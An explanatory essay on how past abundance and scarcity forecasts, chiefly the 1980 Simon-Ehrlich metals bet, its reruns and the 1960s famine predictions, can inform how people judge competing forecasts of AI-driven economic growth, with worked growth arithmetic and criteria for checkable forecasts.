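# What past forecasts of abundance and scarcity teach about judging AI economic predictions

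## What abundance and scarcity forecasts claim, and what checking them requires

An abundance forecast is a prediction that goods, energy or income will become much more plentiful, and a scarcity forecast is a prediction that resources or growth will run short. Economists, biologists, engineers and company founders have published many of both since the 1960s. A few have bet on them, as the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich did in 1980 over the prices of five metals.

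Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI may bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Economists mostly expect much less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and the median forecast for US growth up to 2030 was 2.5 percent a year. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

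Earlier disputes of this kind can help someone who has to choose between forecasts of 10 percent and 2.5 percent. Many of their deadlines have passed, so the outcomes are on record, along with the reasons people gave at the time. Interpreting that record requires a few definitions and some arithmetic, because the two sides were often talking about different quantities.

### Five measures

The real price of a good is its price adjusted for general inflation. If a tonne of copper goes from $8,000 to $9,000 while prices in general rise by 20 percent, its real price has fallen, because $9,000 now buys only what $7,500 bought at the start.

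Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Only final goods and services count, to avoid double counting, so the flour in a baker's bread is not counted separately. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes American GDP both in current dollars and in "real" terms, adjusted for inflation, and news reports usually give real growth rates. GDP leaves out used goods, volunteer work and the care that stay-at-home parents give their children, among other things, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?* These gaps could matter a good deal for AI, since a free chatbot answer that replaces a paid consultation may lower measured output while leaving the person no worse off. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that GDP may miss part of what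 people gain from AI.

A forecaster who predicts that people will be richer is predicting growth in GDP per capita, or in something close to it. GDP per capita is GDP divided by population, so if GDP grows 2.5 percent in a year when the population grows 0.5 percent, GDP per capita grows about 2 percent.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In 2025, private businesses outside farming produced 2.6 percent more output with 0.4 percent more hours of work, so their labour productivity rose 2.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026).

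Total factor productivity (TFP) is harder to picture. It is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital (machines, buildings, software) explains. The method, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook traces to the economist Robert Solow, is a subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth + labour's share × labour growth)

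The shares are the fractions of total income that go to capital and to labour. In 2025 the same businesses used 2.7 percent more capital and 1.1 percent more labour, counting improvements in workers' skills as extra labour. Combined input rose 1.7 percent and output rose 2.6 percent. The Bureau put TFP growth at 0.8 percent rather than 0.9 because of rounding.

These measures can grow at different rates, and AI might cause this. When a company builds data centres, its workers have more capital to work with, so labour productivity can rise without any gain in TFP. In 2025 extra capital per hour accounted for 0.9 points of the 2.2 percent rise in labour productivity, slightly more than TFP did. Output can also grow more slowly than labour productivity if people work fewer hours. If output per hour rose 5 percent in a year when automation cut total hours by 3 percent, output would rise only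 about 2 percent. A forecast of a productivity boom would then be right even though average income had grown at its ordinary pace.

### Growth arithmetic

An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*n* times its starting size. At 10 percent a year for 15 years, that is 1.10^15, or about 4.2 times. To become *M* times as large in *n* years, an economy must grow at an annual rate of *M*^(1/*n*) − 1.

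| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Income after 30 years (today = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 | 2,620 | 2.6 |

If a country's average income is $80,000, 15 years of growth at 2 percent a year raises it to about $108,000. Growth at 10 percent raises it to about $334,000, and growth at 30 percent, a rate economists often use to mark "explosive growth", raises it to about $4.1 million. Outcomes also differ widely within Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent, since 15 years of growth multiplies income by about four at the low end and about fifteen at the high end.

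Moll and Imas recommend working backwards from figures like these, by first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then converting the answer into a growth rate. Someone who thinks income will double is forecasting growth of 4.7 percent a year, which sounds modest but is more than twice the recent American rate. Moll and Imas use the exercise to argue against double-digit forecasts, and they expect most people to choose lower numbers when asked this way. Perhaps people would, but low answers would only show that they find a tenfold rise in income hard to imagine, and the arithmetic doesn't support either view.

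A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years while companies adopt the technology, doubling income by year 15 requires growth of about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires about 25 percent.

The most common mistake is to confuse a one-time gain with a yearly one. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), cites a 2023 estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs that AI would add 1.5 percent to growth each year. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 projection from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent in total by 2035. A headline could report either as "AI to add 1.5 percent". Over ten years, the Goldman Sachs figure compounds to about 16 percent, roughly ten times the Wharton gain.

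### Four things a forecaster has to supply

A forecast must include a quantity, a date, a probability or range, and a data source before anyone can check it. Forecasters on both sides of the AI debate regularly leave out at least one of these.

Economists can be as vague about quantities as technologists. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked its panel whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person over ten years in the US and Western Europe. The question has a variable and a period but no number. Two panellists who both expected growth to rise by half a percentage point a year could vote on opposite sides, and ten years later nobody could show that either had been wrong.

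Some forecasts give no date. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the cost of intelligence should "eventually" converge to near the cost of electricity. The ratio of the two costs can be measured, but without a deadline the forecast can't be shown wrong in any given year.

A probability or range shows how far off a forecaster can be and still count as right. On 18 September 2026 Elon Musk posted a guess that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, from about 2 percent to about 4, and added "Maybe even more", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). If growth comes in at 3.2 percent, Musk's admirers will point out that it sped up, and his critics that it fell short of 4 percent. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking economists for a low, a middle and a high figure. The pooled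 forecast for the five years to 2030 ran from 0.7 percent a year at the 10th percentile to 4.6 percent at the 90th. A single year of 4 percent growth would therefore be little evidence against the economists' forecast, but a five-year average of 10 percent would be far above what nearly all of them thought possible.

A forecast needs to name its data source because official estimates change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates each quarter's GDP three times as more information comes in. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent from July to September, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3 percent. A prediction of "at least 4 percent" for that quarter was therefore wrong on the first release and right on the second. The choice of period matters as much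 as the choice of release. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), published by the news site Axios, charts quarterly growth that rose from 0.1 percent in early 2025 to 4 percent in the next quarter, then fell to 0.2 percent by the end of that year. One strong quarter is poor evidence of a new trend, so a forecaster who means a lasting change should name a period of several years.

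A trusted judge can check a forecast in place of a data source. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan sums up the disagreement, calls his summary "vague poetry", and then gives the bet's literal terms. The bet runs to the end of 2044, and Caplan will judge whether inflation-adjusted world output has met the condition "conceptually, as opposed to officially". This works only if Karnofsky trusts Caplan, who is also a party to the bet.

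Altman's essay also predicts that in the 2030s intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant", and turning even the energy half into a checkable forecast takes several choices. "Abundant" could mean that people have more energy or that energy costs less, and one can happen without the other. If data centres buy up new power as fast as utilities add it, output and the real price may both rise. If the forecaster means output, electricity generated per person is a reasonable measure, and doubling it is a reasonable reading of "wildly", since doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7 percent a year. The checkable version might read: "There is a 60 percent chance that the United States will generate at least twice as much electricity per person in 2035 as in 2025, on the first full-year figures from the US Energy Information Administration."

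Altman has committed to none of those numbers and might reject them. Each choice that makes a forecast checkable also narrows it, so the forecaster can always reply that the original claim was broader. The intelligence half is harder to check, because no statistical agency counts intelligence and any price series would have to hold the quality of the answers fixed while the models kept improving.

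People who bet money on a forecast do specify a quantity, a date, a data source and a probability. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Moll and three others bet on whether US real GDP per capita will be at least 15 percent above its previous peak by the end of 2033, as measured by a named official data series. The side expecting fast growth stakes $1 against $4, which is fair if its chance of winning is 20 percent. The parties also agreed which of the three official estimates applies if the result is close.

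### The trend baseline

A forecast can meet all four requirements and come true without being evidence of the forecaster's skill. The usual way to judge skill is to compare the forecast's accuracy with that of a trend baseline, which requires no theory and assumes that the recent average rate will continue. Karger and colleagues put average US growth over the five years to 2025 at 2.4 percent, so the trend baseline for the next five years is also 2.4 percent.

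The economists' median of 2.5 percent is almost the same as the 2.4 percent baseline. If growth does average 2.5 percent, the economists will have been right, but repeating the last figure would have been almost as accurate. Forecasters earn credit by departing from the trend and coming closer to the outcome than the trend does. Getting the direction right is not enough. If someone forecasts 4 percent and growth comes in at 3, growth has sped up as predicted, but the forecast missed by a full point and the baseline by only 0.6.

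Professional forecasts can also serve as reference points, but they are not interchangeable with the trend and can be less accurate than it. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project growth of 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run, according to Karger and colleagues. The Federal Reserve's median projection for 2027, which The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) compares with Musk's guess, is 2.4 percent. Moll and Imas use "baseline" more loosely still, for the 4 to 5 percent growth they consider a reasonable expectation over the next 10 to 15 years. Although they are sceptical of explosive growth, their figure will be about two points too high if growth continues as before.

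The baseline also depends on which years go into the average. US private nonfarm output grew 2.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.7 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over 15 years, the earlier rate would raise output by about 37 percent and the later one by about 49 percent. The gap is proportionally larger for TFP, which grew 0.6 percent a year in the earlier period and 1.0 percent in the later one. Someone who picks the period after seeing the result can make a mediocre forecast look good, so the forecast's terms have to specify the period from the start.

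The trend baseline assumes growth will continue at its recent rate, so it misses every turning point, and AI leaders are predicting a turning point. It will be more accurate than their forecasts in quiet decades and much less accurate if the break comes. Judging forecasts by their distance from the outcome works rather poorly for cases in between. Suppose US growth averages 6 percent over the coming decade, two and a half times the recent rate. The trend baseline would miss by 3.6 points and the lower end of Amodei's range by 4, so the person who expected no change would narrowly beat the person who expected a boom. Scoring probabilities works better. If each side had stated in advance its chance of growth above 4, 6 and 10 percent, a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which squares the gap between a stated probability and what happened, would reward whoever had expected the speed-up and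 still penalise overconfidence about 10 percent.

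## The wager between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich

The 1980 bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich had most of what makes a forecast checkable. The two sides agreed on a quantity, a deadline and a way of adjusting for inflation, and in 1990 Ehrlich lost and paid. People have argued ever since about what the result showed, and economists and commentators were still rerunning the bet on new data in 2025.

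Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist whose 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*, warned that population was outgrowing the food supply. He died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). Simon, an economist, died in 1998. James Salzman, a law professor and friend of Ehrlich's, recalls in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that Simon regarded population growth as "a triumph for mankind".

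The bet began after Ehrlich wrote that, if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon replied in *Social Science Quarterly* that he would take that bet, or a more realistic one. He offered to stake $10,000 on his belief that the cost of raw materials outside government control "will not rise in the long run" (quoted in Desrochers 2015, *The Simon-Ehrlich wager 25 years on*). Ehrlich could choose any materials and any date more than a year away.

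### Two theories of scarcity

Ehrlich argued that the earth holds a fixed stock of each metal, so demand rises while the stock shrinks as population grows and people on average use more. Buyers then compete for what is left, and the price goes up. Economists call this view neo-Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Ehrlich was much better known for predicting famine than for predicting expensive metal. Hannah Ritchie, who reviewed the price records for Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), finds it puzzling that he agreed to bet on metals.

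Simon argued that when a price rises, people use less, look for new deposits, find substitutes and recycle, as Pooley and Tupy explain in *Luck or insight*, a Human Progress article that sides with him. The new mines and substitutes remain after the shortage ends, so he expected the price to end up lower than it started. He also thought population growth helped, because more people meant more minds working on the problem. As an example of substitution, Salzman cites Bakelite, an early plastic that billiard ball manufacturers adopted when ivory became expensive. In a column about the bet written soon after it ended, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows described similar substitutions for the metals Ehrlich had picked. Fibre optics and satellites were replacing copper wire, aluminium and plastic were replacing tin in food packaging, and fluorescent lights were replacing tungsten bulbs.

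The two theories make different predictions about the long run, but both allow prices to rise or fall in any one decade. Simon expected temporary price spikes. Under Ehrlich's theory, a metal could stay cheap for decades while the stock ran down, because its price might rise only when buyers saw exhaustion coming and had no good substitute. A ten-year price change therefore could not be strong evidence for either man. Suppose someone is undecided between the two theories, and thinks metals have a 60 percent chance of getting cheaper over ten years if Simon is right and a 40 percent chance if Ehrlich is right. If prices then fall, that person's confidence in Simon should rise only to 60 percent.

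### The terms and the cheque

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted Simon's offer. They picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, which they expected to become much more expensive, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay. Ehrlich's group complained that Simon had cut the stake from the $10,000 he first proposed, but the smaller stake reduced their eventual loss by more than $5,000.

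Pooley and Tupy also describe a clause that made the bet void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August and American troops were already in Saudi Arabia, but the United States and Iraq did not start fighting until January 1991, so the clause did not apply. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The real price of the basket fell by 36 percent over the decade, or about 4.4 percent a year, the figure that Pooley and Tupy give and that Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* repeats. US consumer prices rose about 58 percent, so a basket that had kept pace with inflation would have cost about $1,580 in 1990. The actual basket cost about $1,004, which is $576 less, or 36 percent of $1,580. Our World in Data's account of the payment implies a real fall of 58 percent, or about 8 percent a year, which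 is the result of dividing $576 by the basket's 1980 price of $1,000. That calculation is wrong because the $576 is in 1990 dollars and the $1,000 is in 1980 dollars.

Before adjusting for inflation, the metals cost almost exactly what they had ten years earlier, and Ehrlich lost because nearly everything else had become more expensive. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88 and chromium from $3.90 to $3.70. Tungsten also fell in dollars, while copper and nickel rose by less than inflation. (The basket could not have ended up costing slightly more if all five metals had fallen in dollars, as some accounts say.) Ritchie, who used real prices averaged over each year, found tin and tungsten more than 60 percent cheaper in 1990 than in 1980, copper about 20 percent cheaper, and nickel and chromium only slightly cheaper. On those figures, tin and tungsten account for most of Simon's win. Nickel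 and chromium would both have been above their 1980 prices if the bet had ended in 1989.

### Unequal risks

A price cannot fall below zero, so Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 dollars, and only if all five metals became free. Simon's possible loss had no limit. If the real price of the basket had doubled, he would have owed $1,000, and if it had quadrupled, he would have owed $3,000. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) compares Simon's position to a short sale, in which an investor sells a borrowed asset and has to buy it back later, gaining if the price falls and losing if it rises.

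Because of this asymmetry, an average of what Ehrlich "would have won" in other decades can make volatile prices look like rising ones. Suppose the real price of the basket is equally likely to double or to halve over ten years. The price has no tendency to rise, since a doubling followed by a halving brings it back to where it started. Yet Ehrlich would collect $1,000 half the time and pay $500 the other half, for an average gain of $250.

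The sliding payment also makes it harder to judge how confident the two men were. Fixed odds show roughly how confident each side of a bet must be. Here the payment depended on how far prices moved, so the terms have no single implied probability (the chance of an event at which a bet is fair to both sides). Simon accepted the side with unlimited possible losses, which suggests that he was fairly sure of himself, but nobody can calculate how sure.

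### Rerunning the bet

Because price records for the five metals go back to 1900, other people have been able to rerun Simon and Ehrlich's bet many times over other periods.

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) is the best-known attempt to test whether Simon won by luck. They took US Geological Survey metal prices for 1900 to 2008 and adjusted them for inflation with the Consumer Price Index, using other estimates for the years before the index begins in 1913. For each of the 99 ten-year periods in the data, they calculated the return on equal dollar amounts of the five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61 of these bets (61.6 percent) and Simon 38, and Ehrlich's average return would have been 12.8 percent. The period from 1980 to 1990 was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky.

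Others got different answers. McClintick and Emmett, in a 2005 article that Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won by large margins in five of the ten decades of the twentieth century, and would have won a single bet over the whole century. The economist Mark Perry showed in 2008 that Simon would have won a repeat of the bet from 1990 to 2000. The economist Stephen Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (2025), used David Jacks's price index of 42 commodities.

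| Rerun | What it tracks | Periods | Adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | The five metals as one basket | 99 ten-year windows, 1900–2008 | Consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| McClintick and Emmett | The five metals | Ten decades of the twentieth century | Inflation | Simon wins five |
| Human Progress | The five metals as one basket | 110 ten-year windows, 1900–2019 | Hourly pay of blue-collar workers | Simon wins 54.2% |
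| Our World in Data | Each metal separately | Each decade since 1900 | Consumer prices | About even |
| Kirchner | 42 commodities | 1980 to 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2024 | Inflation | Index below its 1980 level each time |

The result of the bet depended heavily on its start and end dates. When the two sides signed in 1980, mineral prices were at a peak because the oil shock that followed the Iranian revolution had raised the cost of producing energy-intensive goods. Oil prices later plunged, and metal prices fell with them. Meadows reported that many people attributed Simon's win to this timing. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run until 2011. By then, China's rapid industrialisation in the 2000s had pushed up demand for nearly every metal.

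However, Simon let Ehrlich pick the metals and the length of the bet, and did not time it by studying the market. Ehrlich later pointed out that the five metals had risen in price between 1950 and 1975, so he may have expected the rise to continue. If so, his group bought near the top of a long climb.

A single window can also change the average noticeably. Pooley and Tupy quote slightly different results for Kiel's team because they relied on the 2009 working paper, *Luck or Skill?* by Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, which used data only through 2007. It gave Ehrlich an average return of 10.5 percent over 98 windows. Adding the window from 1998 to 2008 raised the average to 12.8 percent. If the other 98 results stayed the same, the new window must have returned about 240 percent, and Simon would have owed roughly $2,400 on a $1,000 bet. That decade would then account for nearly a fifth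 of Ehrlich's hypothetical winnings over more than a century.

For the same reason, the 12.8 percent average is poor evidence that metals tend to become more expensive. It works out to about 1.2 percent a year, and a steady rise at that rate would have returned about 35 percent over 25 years. Kiel and colleagues found an average return of only 15 percent over 25-year windows. Prices that swing widely around a flat level would produce something like this pattern, because a doubling raises the average return more than a halving lowers it.

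Combining the metals in a basket has a similar effect. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, each man wins one metal. But $200 of each is now worth $400 and $100, so a basket of the two has risen from $400 to $500 and Ehrlich wins the bet. Ritchie scored every metal separately and found a pretty even split, while Kiel and colleagues scored the basket and found Ehrlich ahead. This arithmetic, rather than scarcity, probably explains part of the difference.

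The 99 windows overlap, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The window that starts in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with the one that starts in 1981, so a single oil shock or commodity boom affects many windows. The years from 1900 to 2008 contain only about eleven separate decades. Winning 61.6 percent of the windows is then like winning about seven decades out of eleven, and a fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in eleven tosses about 27 percent of the time. Kiel and colleagues showed that Simon had no reliable advantage in a ten-year bet on these metals, but their data can't show that Ehrlich had one either.

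### Prices in dollars and prices in hours

Pooley and Tupy instead divided the price of the basket by the hourly pay of blue-collar workers to get the number of hours those workers had to work to buy it. Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose 2,909 percent and hourly pay rose 23,485 percent, so the price in hours of work fell 87 percent.

Simon does better when the metals are priced in hours of work, but that measure also reflects wage growth. Hourly pay rises for many reasons unrelated to mining, such as better factories and schooling, so almost everything a worker buys looks cheaper in hours than in inflation-adjusted dollars. If a metal became twice as hard to extract while wages tripled, its price in hours could still fall. Hours of work are the right measure of whether ordinary people can afford more metal, but the Consumer Price Index, which the parties used in 1990,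 is better for judging whether metal has become harder to get relative to other goods.

The result in hours also shows that a ten-year bet is a weak test of a long-term trend. A fall of 87 percent over 119 years is a strong trend, averaging about 16 percent per decade. Ehrlich would still have won nearly 46 percent of the ten-year windows, because metal prices swing so much from year to year.

Pooley and Tupy then applied the war clause to their windows. Removing 37 war years left 73 bets, of which Simon would have won 69.9 percent. This result is less convincing because they count the War on Terror as a war, which removes years such as 2008, when metal prices were high and Ehrlich would have done very well. They have a reason for the choice, since the contract did exclude wars. But the United States had not declared war since the 1940s, and someone who takes "at war" to mean a declared war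 would keep most of those windows.

### Was Simon skilful?

Simon's forecast beat the trend baseline if that baseline extends the postwar rise in metal prices that Ehrlich described. He also had evidence from a 1963 book by Barnett and Morse, which concluded that natural resources did not become scarcer in the United States between 1870 and 1957, as the country moved from farming to industry. Someone in 1980 who looked back 100 years would have seen less reason to expect prices to rise than someone who looked back 25.

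Ehrlich's group seems to have bet poorly. Emmett and Grabowski looked at what each man could have known in 1980, including which metals to choose and how much of each to buy. They found that someone who chose the portfolio carefully should have beaten Simon more often than not. The loss may therefore reflect a poor choice of metals as well as a poor theory. Ehrlich told Salzman that he hadn't known enough economics at the time to appreciate how strongly markets can push commodity prices down.

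Long-run prices are better evidence than the bet. Ritchie found that the real prices of the five metals have fluctuated around a fairly steady level since 1900, with chromium perhaps an exception. Yet the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and about 250 times as much nickel. If growing demand were using up a fixed stock in the way Ehrlich described, growth on that scale should have clearly raised prices by now. In a 2018 study that Ritchie cites, Martin Stuermer found basically no trend in mineral prices as far back as 1840.

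Flat prices fall short of Simon's theory, which was that shortages end with prices lower than before. After adjusting for inflation, the five metals don't show this consistently. Kirchner reports that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a hypothetical bet made in 1900. By 2024, only copper and nickel were below their 1900 prices, a change he attributes largely to China's boom and the war in Ukraine. Jacks's index of 42 commodities has risen modestly since 1950. Still, the claim in Simon's original challenge, that costs "will not rise in the long run", has held up fairly well, unlike Ehrlich's expectation of steep increases.

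### What prices leave out

Ehrlich did not think losing the bet had refuted him. He compared Simon to "the guy who jumps off the Empire State Building" and says on the way down that everything is going well so far. Meadows quotes him as saying that metal prices would still go up eventually, but that this was a minor point, because he worried most about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impacts.

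Part of this complaint is that prices are a poor measure of how much of something is left. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices reflect how scarce one kind of resource is relative to another, and cannot show whether resources as a whole are running out. If copper, tin and every other material became harder to get at the same pace, their relative prices would not need to change. The objection is right about relative prices within a group of resources, but it is weaker against the 1980 bet, which compared metals with a consumer price index that also covers rent, haircuts and medical care. A general shortage of materials would raise metal prices faster than the price of haircuts, and over the whole period since 1900 metals haven't become much more expensive by that comparison. Prices can still mislead for a decade or two. A cartel or a war can raise a metal's price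 when plenty is left in the ground, and sellers who expect a substitute may keep the price low even when little remains.

Salzman's objection is harder to answer. Nobody owns or sells public goods such as clean air, a stable climate and biodiversity, so they have no market price. Simon's mechanism depends on rising prices to prompt people to conserve and invent. When a factory pollutes the air, no price rises and nobody earns anything by finding a substitute for clean air. Salzman thinks Simon was right about traded goods and Ehrlich was right about what mattered more. One can accept the first claim without the second. Governments can put a price on pollution or ban it, and past metal prices are very weak evidence about whether they will.

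### The rematch that never happened

After 1990 Simon offered to raise the stake to $20,000, again letting Ehrlich choose the resources and dates. Ehrlich refused. In 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered instead to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004.

Five of the trends concerned the atmosphere: global temperature, carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide, ozone near the ground, and sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia. Another five concerned supplies per person of fertile cropland, agricultural soil, rice and wheat, firewood in developing countries, and fish caught in the ocean. They also bet on a shrinking area of virgin tropical forest, fewer surviving species, more AIDS deaths, falling sperm counts with more reproductive disorders, and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenth of humanity. The list, which Econlib (2008)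 reprints, includes reasons, such as the threat of more droughts and floods for temperature.

Simon turned down all 15 bets. He compared his own position to predicting that athletes would on average perform better at the next Olympics than at the last, and said Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the condition of the track, the weather or the officials. He said he would rather bet on "measures of actual welfare", such as life expectancy, illness, food prices and calories per person.

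In a two-part 2021 paper, *Care to Wager Again?*, Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak worked out who would have won the bets. Bryan Caplan sets out their results in *Truth Serum*, on Bet On It. By 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With the latest data the researchers had, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, with three undecided. AIDS deaths, for example, rose sharply as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted, then fell steeply after the deadline.

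All three researchers lean towards Simon, so their count of eleven to one against him is probably not biased in Ehrlich's favour. Some of the verdicts rest more on logic than on data. Agricultural statisticians don't measure "fertile cropland", for instance, but population grew so much in those ten years that the amount per person must have fallen.

Winning eleven of these bets would not have shown much skill. Ehrlich and Schneider proposed that 15 existing trends would continue, so the trend baseline would have given the same predictions and the same score. Atmospheric carbon dioxide, the easiest case, had risen every year since scientists began measuring it continuously in the 1950s.

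Several of the trends would also have come true if Simon was right about the world. People burn less firewood when they can afford gas or electricity, so less firewood per person may mean that families are richer. Cropland per person should fall as yields improve, and Simon had pointed out in his 1981 book, *The Ultimate Resource*, that farmers needed less and less land to feed each person. The rich can pull further ahead of the poor while both gain. A bet on trends like these can't show whether Simon's theory or Ehrlich's is right.

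Simon's analogy fits some items on the list better than others. AIDS deaths measure human welfare directly, and mortality was on his own list of acceptable measures. He could have replied that deaths from one disease can rise while people live longer overall, which is what happened. Sulphur dioxide damages people's lungs, so it also affects welfare fairly directly. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1994 and 2004 will still be warming the planet decades later, and life expectancy in 2004 could not reflect that future damage. If the worry is about harm in 2050, people can only measure physical conditions, such as greenhouse gas levels, in advance.

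Simon had two other reasons for refusing, according to Desrochers and his co-authors. He thought governments caused many environmental problems by meddling with markets or failing to secure property rights, whereas his theory was about what people do when they are free to respond to prices. He had excluded government-controlled materials from the 1980 bet for the same reason. He also believed that pollution rises early in a country's growth and falls once its people are rich enough to care about it, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. On that view, a ten-year bet on pollution in Asia would cover a period when pollution was still rising.

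Simon would have won bets on most of the measures he preferred. Worldwide life expectancy was 66.1 years when the bets would have started, and it had reached 68.7 by the 2004 deadline and 72.6 by 2018. Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose 7 percent by 2004 and a further 17 percent by 2015, although Ehrlich and Schneider had expected to win their bet on ocean catches. Food supply per person also increased. Of the measures Simon suggested, he would have lost only on skin cancer deaths, judging by a mild rise in skin cancer rates. But life expectancy had been rising for decades before 1994, so he too was proposing to bet on existing trends.

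Most of the predictions on both lists came true. Carbon dioxide and life expectancy, for example, both rose. Either man would therefore probably have won a bet on his own list. They mainly disagreed about whether the damage on Ehrlich's list would eventually reverse the gains on Simon's, and a ten-year bet on either list could not have settled that.

Caplan takes a more hopeful lesson from the episode. Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation but ended up offering 15 moderate claims, and Caplan thinks the prospect of losing money made him more careful. That may be part of the explanation, but people who have just lost a famous bet have other reasons to choose safer claims. A remark quoted by a reader on Econlib suggests that "Steve and Paul" took up "this betting foolishness" partly in the hope of making Simon retract a claim they thought dangerous. People who bet to win an argument will look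 for the claims they are surest of, whether or not those are the ones in dispute.

### The timber bet

Simon made one more bet on prices and lost. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would fall over the next five years. By 1997 he expected the price to stay above its 1996 level, so he paid South four years early. The price did stay above that level.

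Five years were too short for new planting to increase the supply of sawtimber, even though the ability to plant more trees makes timber look like an easier case for Simon than metal. A pine takes a couple of decades or more to grow large enough for a sawmill, so trees that landowners planted in response to high prices in 1996 could not have reached the market by 2001. Buyers had time to use less wood or switch to other materials, but Simon's theory also relies heavily on new supply.

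## Famine forecasts and The Limits to Growth

Ehrlich lost money on metals, but he was famous for his forecasts about food, whose dates have also passed. He was one of several writers in the late 1960s and early 1970s who warned that a growing population would soon run short of food, land and raw materials. The most elaborate warning was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, based on a computer model of the world. The famine forecasts clearly failed, but the computer model is much harder to judge.

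### Forecasts with dates

*Famine 1975!* (1967), by the brothers William Paddock, an agronomist, and Paul Paddock, a retired diplomat, forecast that by about 1975 hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could give away. The Paddocks wanted the United States to give out food aid by triage, as army doctors do when they pass over the wounded they can't save. According to a review on The PorPor Books Blog, they put Egypt, India and Haiti in the "can't be saved" group, which would get no food.

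A year later, Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* praised the Paddocks' plan. It opened by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever crash programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The Wire also quotes Ehrlich's claims that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, and that he knew of no informed person who expected it to be self-sufficient in food by 1971.

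He also sketched three scenarios and called the most hopeful one appealing, even though it assumed that up to half a billion people would starve, according to Paleo-Future (2007). Half a billion deaths over ten years would have meant about 50 million extra deaths a year among fewer than 4 billion people, enough to double the death rate.

Ehrlich traced his alarm to a 1966 taxi ride through crowded streets in Delhi. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris about 8 million. Delhi grew quickly over the next decade, mostly because people moved there from other parts of India to find work. The crowds Ehrlich saw were therefore poor evidence about birth rates and no evidence about harvests.

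### What happened to food and famine

The world's death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to an encyclopedia entry on *The Population Bomb*. The world's population has more than doubled since the book came out, and calories per person have risen 24 percent. Food supply has grown faster than population on every continent over the past 60 years, according to an opinion piece from the Genetic Literacy Project.

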